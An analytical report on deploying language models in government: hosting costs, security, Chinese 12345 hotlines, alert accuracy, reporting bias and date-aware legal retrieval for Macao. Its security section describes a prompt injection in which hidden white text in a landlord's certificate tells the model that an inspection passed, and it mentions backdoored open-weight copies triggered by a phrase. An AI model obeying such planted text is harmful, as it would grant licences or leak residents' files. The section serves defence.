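Yicai's *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Glimmer, designed for local use, and Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship of the Chinese company Alibaba, both came out in August 2026. A server with eight 141 GB GPUs has 1,128 GB of memory. It can hold DeepSeek R1 at 8 bits with room to spare, but it can't hold Qwen3.8-Max even at 4 bits. Judging by its full name, Qwen3.8-Max uses only about 95 billion of its parameters for each word or part of a word. That reduces computation but not memory, because the next word may need different parameters.

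Moon and colleagues ran a small version of Llama 3.1 on the Canadian child welfare notes. Their copy was compressed to about five bits per parameter and took up 4.9 GB, which an ordinary laptop can hold. An office that plans to run a compressed model should test the compressed copy, since published scores may come from the full one.

The machine also needs working memory for each person using it. A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps notes on every token in the conversation. In the small Llama 3.1, each of the 32 layers stores two sets of 1,024 numbers per token. At two bytes a number, that makes

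32 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

A caseworker who gives the model 8,000 tokens of notes, roughly a dozen pages, therefore uses about 1 GB. Twenty caseworkers doing so at once use 21 GB. The model itself takes up 16 GB at 16 bits, so the total is 37 GB. A 24 GB card would run the same model well in a demonstration but would have room for only about seven such caseworkers at once. Buyers should size a machine for its busiest hour and its longest documents.

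### What each request costs

A rented model costs money for each token, while a server costs about the same however much it is used. AWS advises public bodies to estimate their daily traffic and find the point at which rental spending would exceed the full cost of hosting, including hardware, power and operations. This method is sound. AWS also concludes that the best choice is often a mid-sized open model in the organisation's own cloud, which is a kind of cloud AWS sells.

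DeepSeek's V4 Pro is a useful example because an agency can either rent it or download it. Yicai reports that from 17 August 2026, the company's peak price was 9 yuan per million tokens of new input and 27 yuan per million tokens of output. Suppose a resident's message and the relevant rules total 3,000 tokens, and the model drafts a 500-token reply. The input costs 0.027 yuan and the output 0.0135 yuan, for a total of about 0.6 US cents at 6.9 yuan to the dollar.

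For the agency's own server, assume a fixed cost of $200,000 a year to cover depreciation, electricity and part of an engineer's time. Real quotes will vary a lot. With 250 working days a year, the comparison looks like this:

| | 500 requests a day | 200,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rented, per request | 0.6 cents | 0.6 cents |
| Rented, per year | about $730 | about $293,000 |
| Own server, per request | $1.60 | 0.4 cents |
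| Own server, per year | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Buying a server and renting cost the same at about 136,000 requests a day, far more than most town halls receive. The right-hand column may understate the server's cost, because 200,000 requests over an eight-hour day is about seven every second, and one machine may not keep up. If the agency has to buy a second, its cost rises to 0.8 cents a request and renting is cheaper again.

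Rental prices also change faster than an agency can replace its servers. Before the August increase, the same request cost under 0.2 cents and the break-even point was about 460,000 requests a day. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese developers cut some prices by as much as 99% over six months and introduced peak and off-peak rates. An agency that buys hardware to save money therefore has to guess what rental prices will be several years ahead.

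An agency that would be content with an open-weight model on its own server could also rent that model, so it should compare the server's cost with that rental price. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Rhodium that put a standard task at $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the strongest version of Claude, Anthropic's model. On these numbers, few single offices can justify a large server on cost alone. A server looks like a better bargain when compared with the strongest closed models, because at $3 a task, $200,000 buys only about 270 tasks per working day over a year.

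### Sharing one system among many offices

Offices can use servers more fully by sharing them. If a province has fifty counties that each make 4,000 requests a day, fifty separate servers would cost $10 million a year, or 20 cents a request. Two large shared servers would cost $400,000 a year, or 0.8 cents a request.

The Chinese guidelines of October 2025 follow this logic. Provinces may install computing and models centrally and offer them to lower governments over a government network. Prefectures, the next level down, deploy under their province's requirements. Counties and anything smaller should "in principle" reuse the higher level's system. For common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should adopt products already on the market that their developers have filed with the regulator. Specialised work such as law enforcement may justify a model trained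 for the purpose. The guidelines also suggest that companies build and run systems while governments pay according to use, which would leave the idle hardware with the company rather than the county.

The regulator had reason for its stated worries about waste, isolated "model silos" and the security risks of fragmentation. CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023) had counted at least 56 vendors whose large models were already deployed in Chinese government, when governments worldwide had no unified way of deploying them. A county with two IT staff is also unlikely to secure a server as well as a provincial team would.

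Sharing a model also has drawbacks. If the provincial model misreads a rule, all fifty counties may give the same wrong answer at once, and if it goes down, all fifty hotlines lose it. A county that wants a correction has to wait its turn with the province. The words "in principle" allow exceptions, but the guidelines don't specify when a county may claim one. A province could reduce these problems by letting counties maintain their own local documents for the shared model to use, and by testing each update in a few counties before releasing it to the rest.

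### What local running gains and what it costs

Running a model locally is seldom cheaper, so the case for it depends on other benefits, most obviously confidentiality. Fewer outsiders handle the data, and some records, like the Canadian child welfare notes, are too sensitive for their owners to upload.

An agency with its own copy of a model decides when to change versions. This matters because versions can differ greatly. The final version of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 62.7 on a test of programming agents, up from 12.8 for the preview version. Any office would welcome that improvement, but a change that large can also disrupt carefully tested instructions. Keeping a version also helps with appeals. If a claimant appeals a year later, the agency can run the same model on the same file and see what the official saw. The agency still has to upgrade, because old versions fall behind and the Chinese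 guidelines call for regular updates to the underlying models, but it can run its own tests first and keep the old copy for appeals.

Continuity of access became a practical concern on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. The order gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to disable both models for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that over 100 US companies and federal agencies regained Mythos in late June and that Fable was back worldwide by 1 July.

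For an office that relied on Fable, the interruption lasted up to 19 days. Suppose the software had been sorting 600 messages a day, and an official would need three minutes for each. Sorting them by hand would have taken 30 hours of work a day, or about four more people. An office that had cut those posts would have fallen behind quickly. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a prepared customer could have switched to one.

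It could happen again, and public bodies outside the United States have the most to worry about. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now controls the release of leading American models in practice, and notes that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center is a frequent critic of the administration, which calls its framework voluntary. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) points out that the framework remains unpublished and that it is unclear whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

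Downloaded weights are much harder to withdraw. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Downloaded weights also protect users when a provider runs short of computing capacity. The Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It planned to release the weights within days, which would let other organisations run the model themselves.

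However, running a model locally doesn't protect an agency from its own government. In February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026), the Pentagon was running Claude on both classified and ordinary networks. The order applied to both, with a six-month phase-out. FedScoop found that uses ranging from coding help to workflow automation faced being changed or retired. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and, TechRadar reports, had early problems. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, removed Anthropic from a shared platform where agencies can try several companies'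 models. It restored the company after a court injunction on 26 March (GSA, 2026).

For most offices, the cheaper safeguard is a second model from another supplier that staff have already tested on the office's own cases. This could be an open-weight model rented from a cloud company, which the agency could move to its own machines if it had to.

The usual objection to running models locally is that they are weaker, and how much weaker depends on their size. The gap is smaller than it was for the largest open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that a Mozilla study put them about four months behind the best American ones. But these models need the largest servers. A town that can afford only one graphics card would be running a 30-billion-parameter model, which is much further behind the best rented one. *Looking at local AI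 models*, from Nava, a firm that works with governments, describes an email drafter, a document search and a plain-language checker built on a laptop with 24 GB of memory. It reports anecdotally that small models did quite well on narrow tasks such as summarising and sorting. It describes the tools as quick experiments, not production tools, and leaves open how such models cope with more complex reasoning.

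Upkeep is the cost that enthusiasts most often leave out. Someone has to replace failed parts, install updates, test new versions and respond when the system stops working. Few public bodies can spare staff for this work. A procurement notice for the *AI³ Delivery Partners Project* shows that Britain's Department for Business and Trade sought outside specialists even though it has a data team. The programme covers both building and maintaining AI tools. Hardware also sits idle outside office hours. An office open eight hours a day for 250 days a year uses its server for 2,000 of 8,760 hours, or 23% of the time, unless it runs jobs such as translation overnight.

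### Why local does not mean secure

An agency that takes a model in-house also takes over security work that a large provider's staff used to do. The simplest failure is an exposed server. Ollama, the program in Nava's experiments, lets other software send requests to a model and by default requires no password. That is fairly safe while it accepts requests only from its own machine. When an administrator gives colleagues access, one wrong firewall setting may expose it to the whole internet. A stranger could then use the office's GPUs, delete its models or, if the same server can search case files, ask about residents. The administrator can catch the mistake in minutes by trying to connect from outside the building.

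Outdated software is a risk that builds more slowly. A commercial provider fixes a flaw once for all its customers, but an agency with its own server has to notice the flaw and install the fix itself. Isolated networks tend to get fixes last because someone has to carry them in by hand. Until then, the isolation blocks most outside attackers, but it doesn't stop an employee or an infected disk.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and upload it again under a familiar-looking name. The altered copy might behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input, and ordinary testing would probably miss that. Files in some older formats can also run hidden code when loaded. An agency should download from the developer, avoid those formats, and compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer publishes. A matching fingerprint proves that nobody changed the file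 on the way, but not that the developer trained the model honestly.

None of these defences keeps out malicious text, because the office asks people to submit documents. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions to the model inside a document. A landlord applying for a licence might attach a safety certificate with a line of white text on a white background, telling the software that an inspector has already approved the property. The official would see a normal certificate, but the model would read the hidden line and might act on it, whether it runs in a foreign data centre or in the town hall. Very long documents can also overload a local server. One attachment of 100,000 tokens contains as much text as 33 of the ordinary requests in the cost example, and a single server has little spare capacity to process a few hundred such attachments.

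The Chinese guidelines tell departments to detect and block both kinds of attack, control access and audit the logs regularly. Filters will miss some hidden instructions, so the possible harm also depends on what the model is able to do. An official can still find the missing inspection if the model only suggests a queue for the landlord's application. But if the model can issue licences or send email, the hidden line could make it grant the landlord a licence or send other applicants' files to a stranger. An office should therefore not give those powers to any model that reads documents from the public, and the software should show officials the full extracted text, including anything invisible on the page.

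## Gathering signals from residents and sensors

Wherever it runs, the model needs records that show what is wrong, where, and how urgent it is. Residents rarely write such records. They call up angry, post a photograph without an address, or send one form about three problems. China's 12345 hotlines turn very large numbers of messages like these into tasks for government departments, and several now use language models to do it.

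### From a phone call to a work order

The hotlines are much older than the software. Shenyang, the capital of Liaoning province, opened a mayor's hotline in 1983, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *4 decades on, gov't hotline in NE China Liaoning's Shenyang evolves* (2023). Beijing's began in 1987 with three operators and one line, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Super Intelligent* (2024). Residents can now call 12345 with complaints, questions and requests of almost any kind. Lin (2026), in *'China Hotline' helps foreigners plug into people-centered governance*, reports that Beijing has merged more than 60 hotlines into 12345 and has over 1,700 operators. Xinhua's *How does a city of 21 million listen?* (2026) reports over 70,000 requests a day, or about 41 for every operator, including those who are off shift.

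In 2024, 86.7% of requests to Beijing's 12345 hotline came by phone, according to the Beijing municipal government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025), so the work usually starts with transcription. Software transcribes the call as it happens and suggests entries from the hotline's knowledge base. The operator edits the transcript into a work order, which is the record a department acts on. It helps to have a person at this step because the caller, unlike someone who posts on a forum, is still on the line and can correct a misheard street name.

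The software can then classify the complaint by subject and propose a department. Somebody also has to work out where the problem is. Callers say "behind the school" or use a shop's old name, and a crew that drives to the wrong Station Road loses an hour. *Geographic entity extraction and correction methods* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes software that extracts and corrects place names from 12345 calls.

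Next, software compares the subject, place and time of each new report with those of open cases and attaches likely duplicates to the matching case. It should keep every duplicate and its arrival time, because researchers can use them to work out which neighbourhoods are slow to report problems.

The office then ranks what is left. American police dispatchers use a standard priority scale, which *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) reduces to five levels to test eleven language models for bias. The second-highest level, for violent events that need an officer immediately, accounts for 46% of real dispatches. A scale that puts nearly half of cases on one level does not help much in deciding who gets the first car, so a city should test its own scale on a past storm before relying on it. It can also check for bias by submitting the same flood message twice,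 changing only the sender's name or district.

Sensor readings need no transcription, and the city already knows where each sensor is, but it needs a rule for when a reading becomes an alert. An ultrasonic gauge above a junction measures the distance to whatever is below it, so a van can look like deep water. Waiting for three high readings in a row would screen out most passing traffic but delay alerts by a few minutes. Newer platforms combine residents' reports with sensor data. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* describes a Chinese platform that analyses complaints together with photographs, monitors cameras for urban problems and looks up similar past cases.

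### Who measured Liaoning's 95%

The best-known claim about these steps concerns how the hotline chooses a lead department when a complaint involves several. *City officials looking for DeepSeek help* (Ma, 2025) quotes Zhang Shijia, the head of the technical department of Liaoning's hotline platform, who said that manual assignment was only about 85% accurate and that DeepSeek had raised accuracy to over 95%.

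If both figures are right, misdirected complaints fall from 150 in every 1,000 to 50, so 100 fewer residents wait while departments pass their case around. But the figures come from the person responsible for the technology, and the article doesn't state the sample size, the test period or, most importantly, who decided which department was right. The test was reasonable if the hotline compared the model's choices with the departments that eventually solved each case. If it instead used the departments that staff first picked by hand, about 15% of the reference answers were wrong, and a model that scored 95% would have repeated most of those mistakes.

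The accompanying efficiency claim changed as it spread through three reports, none of which describes a measurement. In February 2025, Global Times' *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China* reported that organising data was expected to become 20 times as efficient. By 5 March, Ma was reporting the gain as achieved. In September, *Liaoning’s 12345 Hotline System Integrates DeepSeek* (2025) credited the model with a nearly twentyfold gain in "work efficiency" and turned the 95% into a general "processing accuracy rate".

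Still, 95% is plausible. *基于语义分析的智能分类和自助派单方法研究*, a journal study of 12345 work orders, used the older language models BERT and ERNIE to classify over 84% of orders correctly and dispatch over 75% successfully. A newer model should do better. A city could check this itself by having two experienced officials agree on the right lead department for 400 closed cases that involved several departments, without seeing what the software or the original staff chose. A system that is right 95% of the time would usually score between 93% and 97% on this test.

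### What a buyer should ask about alerts

Unlike hotline callers, hardly anyone posting on social media wants something from the government, so a system that reads posts has to find a few real problems among thousands of harmless messages. Cheong and colleagues report that their risk alerts in Macao caught 98% of the cases they should have caught (the recall), with a "false alarm rate" within 5%.

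The second figure is undefined and could mean either of two things. Suppose the system reads 10,000 posts a day, 20 of which describe real problems.

| | If 5% of harmless posts trigger an alert | If 5% of alerts are false |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems caught | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| False alerts | 499 | 1 |
| Total alerts a day | about 519 | about 21 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 3.8% | 95% |
| Staff time at three minutes an alert | 26 hours | 1 hour |

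Under the first meaning, about 25 in every 26 alerts are worthless, and the city needs more than three full-time officials to read them all. The officials would probably soon stop reading carefully. Under the second meaning, the system wrongly flags only about one harmless post in 10,000, which would be a remarkable result.

A supplier's accurate test results can still mislead a buyer, because the share of alerts that are false depends on how common real problems were in the test. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) tested a version of Llama on 13,485 pictures, with 2.6 flooded scenes for every dry one. The model detected 74% of the floods, and 98% of the pictures it labelled as flooded were correct. Those figures imply that it mislabelled about 4% of the dry scenes. At the same error rates, 10,000 pictures with only 20 floods among them would produce about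 15 correct alerts and some 390 false ones, so fewer than 4% of the alerts would be real.

Recall is harder to check because someone has to find the problems the system missed. At 98% recall, the Macao system would miss two problems in five days, hidden among nearly 50,000 posts it had not flagged.

In *Bayesian Modeling of Zero-Shot Classifications for Urban Flood Detection*, Franchi, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 926,212 dashboard-camera images from a storm in New York on 29 September 2023. They asked a model that can read pictures whether each image showed more than a foot of standing water, and it flagged 0.2% of them. They then checked 500 of the flagged images by hand, along with 500 that the model had passed over. Of the flagged images, 65.8% showed a flood, compared with 0.6% of the unflagged ones.

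That 0.6% amounts to about 5,500 flooded images, compared with only about 1,200 among the images the model flagged. On these figures, the model missed roughly four flooded images in five. The estimate is very rough because it rests on three images in the sample, and many images may show the same flooded street. Franchi and colleagues combine the results for each area with those of its neighbours and with other flood data instead of relying on single images. This is a sensible way to use a weak detector.

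The results also matter for choosing hardware. The model's 8-billion-parameter version was correct on only 15.2% of the images it flagged, compared with 65.8% for the 13-billion-parameter version. The larger version took about a week to process the whole set on six graphics processors, which is far too slow for sending out a crew the same night. Current models would do better, but a city should time its own system on as many images as it would receive in a storm.

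A buyer should ask how many posts the supplier tested, how many of them described real problems, what the supplier counted as real, and how many alerts a day to expect from the volume of posts in the buyer's own city. In the Macao report, the 98% refers to catching "major public opinion", and the system raises its alerts partly by separating rational suggestions from negative emotion. It might therefore miss a calm message about sewage coming up through the floor but raise an alert about angry complaints over a festival programme.

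### Who reports and who stays silent

Even a perfect alert system covers only the people who report problems. A street without complaints may be dry, or it may be flooded and its residents haven't called. Most of the evidence on underreporting comes from New York's 311 system, the American counterpart of 12345.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports to separate the two explanations. Once a first report showed that a problem existed, they counted the further reports that arrived before the city inspected or repaired it, up to a cut-off such as 100 days. Suppose ten fallen branches lie for a combined 50 days after their first reports and attract 25 more reports. People are reporting each branch about once every two days, so the first report probably took about two days to arrive as well.

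They applied this method to 223,416 requests about street trees made between mid-2017 and mid-2020, adjusting for the type of problem, the state of the tree and the risk. The first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition took 2.2 days on average in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, the averages were 111 and 221 days. Denser, richer and whiter neighbourhoods, and those with more graduates, reported problems faster. Including the city's response time, the typical high-risk case took up to two days to resolve in Manhattan and up to 14 in Queens. The method works only for public problems that strangers come across independently, so it can't measure delays in reporting bedbugs.

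Reports from neighboring areas offer another clue, because floods rarely stop at a boundary. If residents report flooding in every area around one with no reports, that area is probably flooded too. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) builds a model on this idea. The paper fits it to roughly the first four hours of reports after Hurricane Ida in 2021, by which time 177 of 2,221 census tracts (areas of a few thousand people) had reported a flood. Across three storms, it estimates that the reporting rate was 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents, and 18% higher for white residents than for Hispanic residents. Without a record of where the water actually was, the paper could test its real-storm predictions only against later reports, which are subject to the same bias.

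*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9,615,863 resident reports from 2021 to 2023 with 1,041,415 city inspections, excluding inspections prompted by complaints. Predictions from a model trained on reports alone had a correlation of only 0.10 with the inspectors' ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Adding inspections to the training data raised the correlation to 0.53. Reports revealed almost nothing about actual conditions for four of the five kinds of inspection, including streets and parks; the exception was rats. This result should concern any city that relies on complaints to locate its problems.

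The pattern may differ elsewhere. *Crowd-based spatial risk assessment of urban flooding* found that more flood calls came from areas of Detroit with more poverty and more Black, immigrant and older residents. The study counts calls, and those areas may flood more often, so the finding does not contradict the New York studies. But it suggests that a city should measure its own reporting gap before applying a correction from New York.

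Some people call a hotline without leaving a usable record. *Mental Health Support Hotlines as Capacity-Limited Services* (2026) examined one site of China's 12356 mental health hotline over 163 days in 2025. Operators assessed the caller in only 14,676 of 68,371 attempted calls. For the rest, the site's records show the time of the call but not the reason for it. Some were repeat attempts by the same person, and the 12345 hotline may well answer a larger share of its calls. But any hotline that counts only completed calls will underestimate demand in its busiest hours, which often come during a storm.

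### Finding the missing reports

Flood sensors leave gaps in coverage, as resident reports do. Franchi and colleagues estimated that 1,003,940 New Yorkers live in areas at high risk of flooding. About 433,000 of them live in areas where no one reported flooding to 311 during the storm, and about 928,000 live in areas without a flood sensor. For 113,738 people, the city had no report, no sensor and no forecast of standing water. Their map also shows where 25 more sensors would cover the most risk.

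Inspections that do not depend on complaints are the most reliable correction. Suppose a city can inspect 100 drains a week and reserves 20 of those visits for randomly chosen streets with no complaints. If it finds five blocked drains, then about a quarter of the streets with no complaints have a problem that the hotline does not show. With 20 visits, the true share could be anywhere from about a tenth to a half, but ten weeks of visits would narrow that range a great deal.

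Targeted visits find more floods than random ones, which are useful for measuring the gap in reporting. Agostini and colleagues simulated sending help to the 100 silent areas (those with no reports) with the highest estimated chance of flooding. When their model allowed for differences in reporting, the people helped were more representative of the population of all silent areas. This version predicted later reports about as well as one that assumed everyone reports alike, so help was allocated more fairly with little or no loss of accuracy.

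The city can also reorder its queue. New York's parks department was considering a rule that would rank cases of the same type by when the problem probably began. For example, a tree reported in Queens today probably became hazardous 4.3 days ago, while one reported in Manhattan yesterday probably became hazardous 3.2 days ago. The Queens tree should therefore go first, even though it was reported later.

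Surveys are better for problems that no inspector can see from the street, such as damp in a flat. Cheong and colleagues would use surveys, feedback forms and polls to supplement what the system collects passively. An open online poll will mostly attract people who complain anyway. Sampling addresses at random and following up by phone or at the door when nobody answers costs more, but it reaches people who would never call. Without a correction like this, a system that learns from its own past dispatches can widen the gap.

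### When listening serves residents

In the Macao report's festival case, a system served both the public and the government's image. Early in an annual festival, software tuned to Cantonese traced negative online comments to the order of the programme and slow crowd management. Officials rearranged the programme and sent out better traffic information while people could still benefit from it. Cheong and colleagues say a potential public opinion crisis became a "successful public relations example". They give no measure of crowding before and after the changes, so it is hard to tell how much visitors gained.

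The two aims coincided at the festival, but they can conflict. In another Macao project, the system monitored a public consultation and alerted departments when discussion surged or turned negative, so that they could "quickly adjust their communication strategies". A better explanation helps if people have misunderstood the plan. If they understand it and dislike it, the consultation was meant to collect their objection, and the department should reconsider the plan before changing how it explains it.

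Surveillance is the more serious worry. The Macao design gathers forum posts around the clock, including complaints from people who have not asked the government for anything, unlike someone who calls 12345 about a broken lift and wants the government to know their address. The Cyberspace Administration of China recommends drones and cameras for inspecting roads and pipes, but the same passage covers "anomalous behavior", and another recommends analysing public reactions to emergencies. Writing in March 2025, Thome found no evidence that China was using DeepSeek for surveillance, repression or military purposes, but considered it highly likely because President Xi Jinping had stressed military-civil integration at that month's legislative meetings. The same list of people who complain often could help an engineer find a failing drain or help the police find an organiser.

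Defenders reply that the hotlines give ordinary people leverage over officials. Shen (2026), in *Beijing's 12345 hotline offers global lessons in people-centered governance*, quotes the Argentine scholar Jorge Gonzalo Fiore Viani, who visited the Beijing centre and called what happens there "like a real democracy". Beijing's policy record is a stronger argument. In 2024 the city chose 13 kinds of frequent complaint, such as parking near housing and traffic around schools, and reports that it completed 372 tasks and introduced 104 policies in response. It also judges departments on their response, resolution and satisfaction rates (Beijing municipal government, 2026), which gives officials a reason to satisfy callers.

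The defenders are right about everyday problems, since a family with cold radiators is much better off in a city that tracks its complaint than in one that ignores it. But the comparison with democracy is weak, because callers cannot vote the officials out, and the city decides which complaints become priorities and grades its own performance. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Review* reports a resolution rate of 97.3% and a satisfaction rate of 97.7% for 2025. A department can raise such scores by fixing the heating or by pressing callers for good ratings. Resolving heating complaints also doesn't show how the system treats people who object to a policy.

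A city's response to an alert is the best guide to why it monitors residents' posts. An alert about a flooded street may get the street drained if it goes to the drainage office. If it goes only to the press office, it will produce a statement, and if it goes to the police, they may visit the resident. A city can design the system to get problems fixed by removing names from posts before analysis, keeping only the problem and the place, and sending each alert to a department that can fix the cause. It can also bar the software from ranking complaints by how angry they sound. It should close an alert only when the flooding or crowding has ended, not when the angry posts stop.

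## Fitting the model to local law and language

Once a question reaches the right office, the answer still has to be correct under local rules. Suppose a resident of Macao phones in December 2026 and asks, in Cantonese, what they need to open an 80-square-metre noodle shop and how long approval will take. A general-purpose model could get the law, the language or the order of approvals wrong.

### Why a general model gets Macao wrong

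The model's most likely legal mistake is to give Hong Kong's rules instead of Macao's. Hong Kong has about ten times as many people, most of whom also speak Cantonese, and follows English-style common law. A model has probably learned much more about Hong Kong's rules than Macao's, so it might describe a Hong Kong restaurant licence to the caller. Mistakes about legal concepts are harder to spot. For example, Macao's Portuguese-derived civil law normally reserves part of an estate for close family whatever the will says, while Hong Kong law gives people much more freedom to choose their heirs.

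The caller may also say *pou tau*, the everyday Cantonese word for a shop, when the law regulates "establishments". Software that searches the law for that word may find nothing. Cheong and colleagues propose adding a list matching Chinese and Portuguese legal terms, along with smaller models trained on local Cantonese. They report 90% accuracy at recognising intent in Cantonese, but that figure comes from analysing public opinion and may not hold for legal questions.

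According to the Municipal Affairs Bureau's *License and Registration Certificate of Food and Beverage Establishments*, the bureau issues the certificate, but the owner may also have to notify the Land and Urban Construction Bureau of building work, declare a grease trap to the Public Works Bureau and supply a Fire Services Bureau checklist for a gas stove. Some of these papers come before the building work and others after it, so an owner who gets the order wrong may pay weeks of rent on a closed shop.

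### A store of rules with dates

The basic remedy is a store of local laws, procedures, forms and fees. In a method called retrieval, software finds the passages relevant to each question and gives them to the model to base its answer on. The answer can then cite a passage that the resident or an official can check.

Every rule in the store needs a start date and an end date. Retrieval usually works by similarity. Software converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that this closeness does not show whether a rule is obsolete. Successive versions of a rule are almost identical, so the method cannot tell them apart. For example, France's standard corporate tax rate fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022, but the article number stayed the same.

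Deleting old versions of a law could remove the rule a case depends on. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the law in force when events happened generally governs them, with some exceptions. An appeal in 2026 over a payment in 2024 may therefore depend on the 2024 rule.

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) measured how much dates matter by asking eleven models 209 questions about French tax law as it stood on particular dates. The models answered 3.0% correctly from memory and 2.7% when they could search only the current text. With a date-aware search of every version of the text, they answered 98.3% correctly. The gap would be much smaller for everyday questions, because the researchers discarded any question that a model could answer from memory and, with one exception, kept only those whose answer no longer appeared in the current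 text.

Tests on German law gave a similar result. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested two older models on 115 questions about recent amendments. Since January 2025, for instance, a German tenant has been able to object to an eviction by email, but an older model would give the previous rule, which required a signed letter. Without retrieval, the models reached the right outcome in 24% and 40% of cases. Web search raised these figures to 63% and 47%, and a store filtered by date raised them to between 83% and 87%. An agency should therefore not rely on web search to keep its answers up to date.

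Keeping the store current takes steady work. Articles in the main French tax code have had 5.7 versions on average, and one has had 94. If a city has 2,000 procedures that each change once a year, and each update takes half an hour, updates take 1,000 hours a year, or more than half of one full-time post. Staff also have to record court rulings, which can change what a rule means without changing its text.

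### A map of who approves what

A knowledge graph is a database of entities and the relations between them. One entry might link "gas stove" to "Fire Services Bureau" by the relation "needs a checklist from". Software can follow these links to list every approval a noodle shop needs, even if no single page lists them all. A graph can also link each law to its amendments. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a graph in which the same lookup always returns the same dated version of a law. Separate lookups check whether a rule is valid on a given date and whether it applies.

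Reorganisations are the main reason a graph takes so much work to maintain. Valles (2025) reported in *Lawmakers review bill eyeing unified catering category* that the bill behind Macao's new catering law cut five categories of venue to two and kept restaurants in hotels under the tourism office. Such a change alters many links at once. If staff miss one, the system will keep sending applicants to the wrong bureau, so each link needs dates and a named official who confirms it.

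### Rules written as code

Some rules are exact enough for an agency to write them as a program, which is called rules as code. The program always gives the same result for the same facts and can show which condition decided the case. This helps most with nested exceptions, where a second rule overrides the first unless a third overrides the second. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) finds that leading models fail on such chains, though it comes from a company that is piloting its own alternative. It adds that hand-built decision trees grow very quickly as exceptions nest, and that people have to audit them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces the practice to a 2018 New Zealand programme and describes later work in Denmark, France and New South Wales, most of it still at the pilot stage.

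Turning a law into code means choosing one reading of it. Bae (2026) coded the rules that decide whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*. New limits took effect in 2015, but a clause at the end of the amending decree let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A programmer who read only the main text would miss that clause. Bae compared the code's results with the status that listed companies had disclosed in 10,901 annual records. Adding the clause raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

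Lawyers could read the clause's effect after March 2018 in two ways. The disclosures supported Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings differed. An answer key that Bae had written would have supported it in all 189. Whoever writes the code should therefore not also write the answers used to test it. Some rules, such as a German hospital rule that depends on "justified substantial doubts", should not be put into code at all.

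Language models can draft the code. The best-known experiments, by researchers at Georgetown University, are dated because they used GPT-4o and older models in 2024 and early 2025. According to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, the researchers first asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of rules for SNAP, the main US food-aid programme. Without reference documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right in three states. When it could search the states' policy manuals, it filled in almost everything correctly. It did worse at writing a program for Georgia's work-registration rule. A simple instruction produced wrong results, a detailed one produced partly correct results, and a three-stage method produced code that would not run.

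Current models write much better code than earlier ones, but it still makes sense to start from a template that people have checked. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) uses one that separates whether a rule applies, whether the case complies, and what the legal consequences are. It also uses one component to write the code and another to check it.

### Fine-tuning on past cases

Fine-tuning, or further training on an agency's own examples, is better for teaching a model language conventions than rules. It can teach the layout of an official letter, local abbreviations or how to sort complaints in Cantonese. But past cases reflect the law at the time, so a model trained on Macao's restaurant files from 2025 would learn approval times that no longer apply. Staff could not delete those times as they would delete a page, and the model would have no passage to cite for them. If earlier officials had refused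 some group too often, the model could also learn to repeat that pattern. The agency needs new labelled examples as practice changes, and has to repeat the training whenever it moves to a new base model.

### The noodle-shop question from start to finish

With these parts in place, software transcribes the call, matches *pou tau* to the legal term, and records the size of the shop and the date. It then searches only the rules in force in December 2026. Law no. 5/2026, which took effect on 1 July, lets most premises of up to 120 square metres register instead of getting a licence. A small program prompts for details of the remaining conditions, such as high-risk building work or a heritage site, and the knowledge graph supplies the list of bureaus. The model then drafts a reply saying that the owner needs a registration certificate, which costs 6,600 patacas including stamp duty and lasts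 two years. Approval takes 12 working days once the documents are complete, not counting construction.

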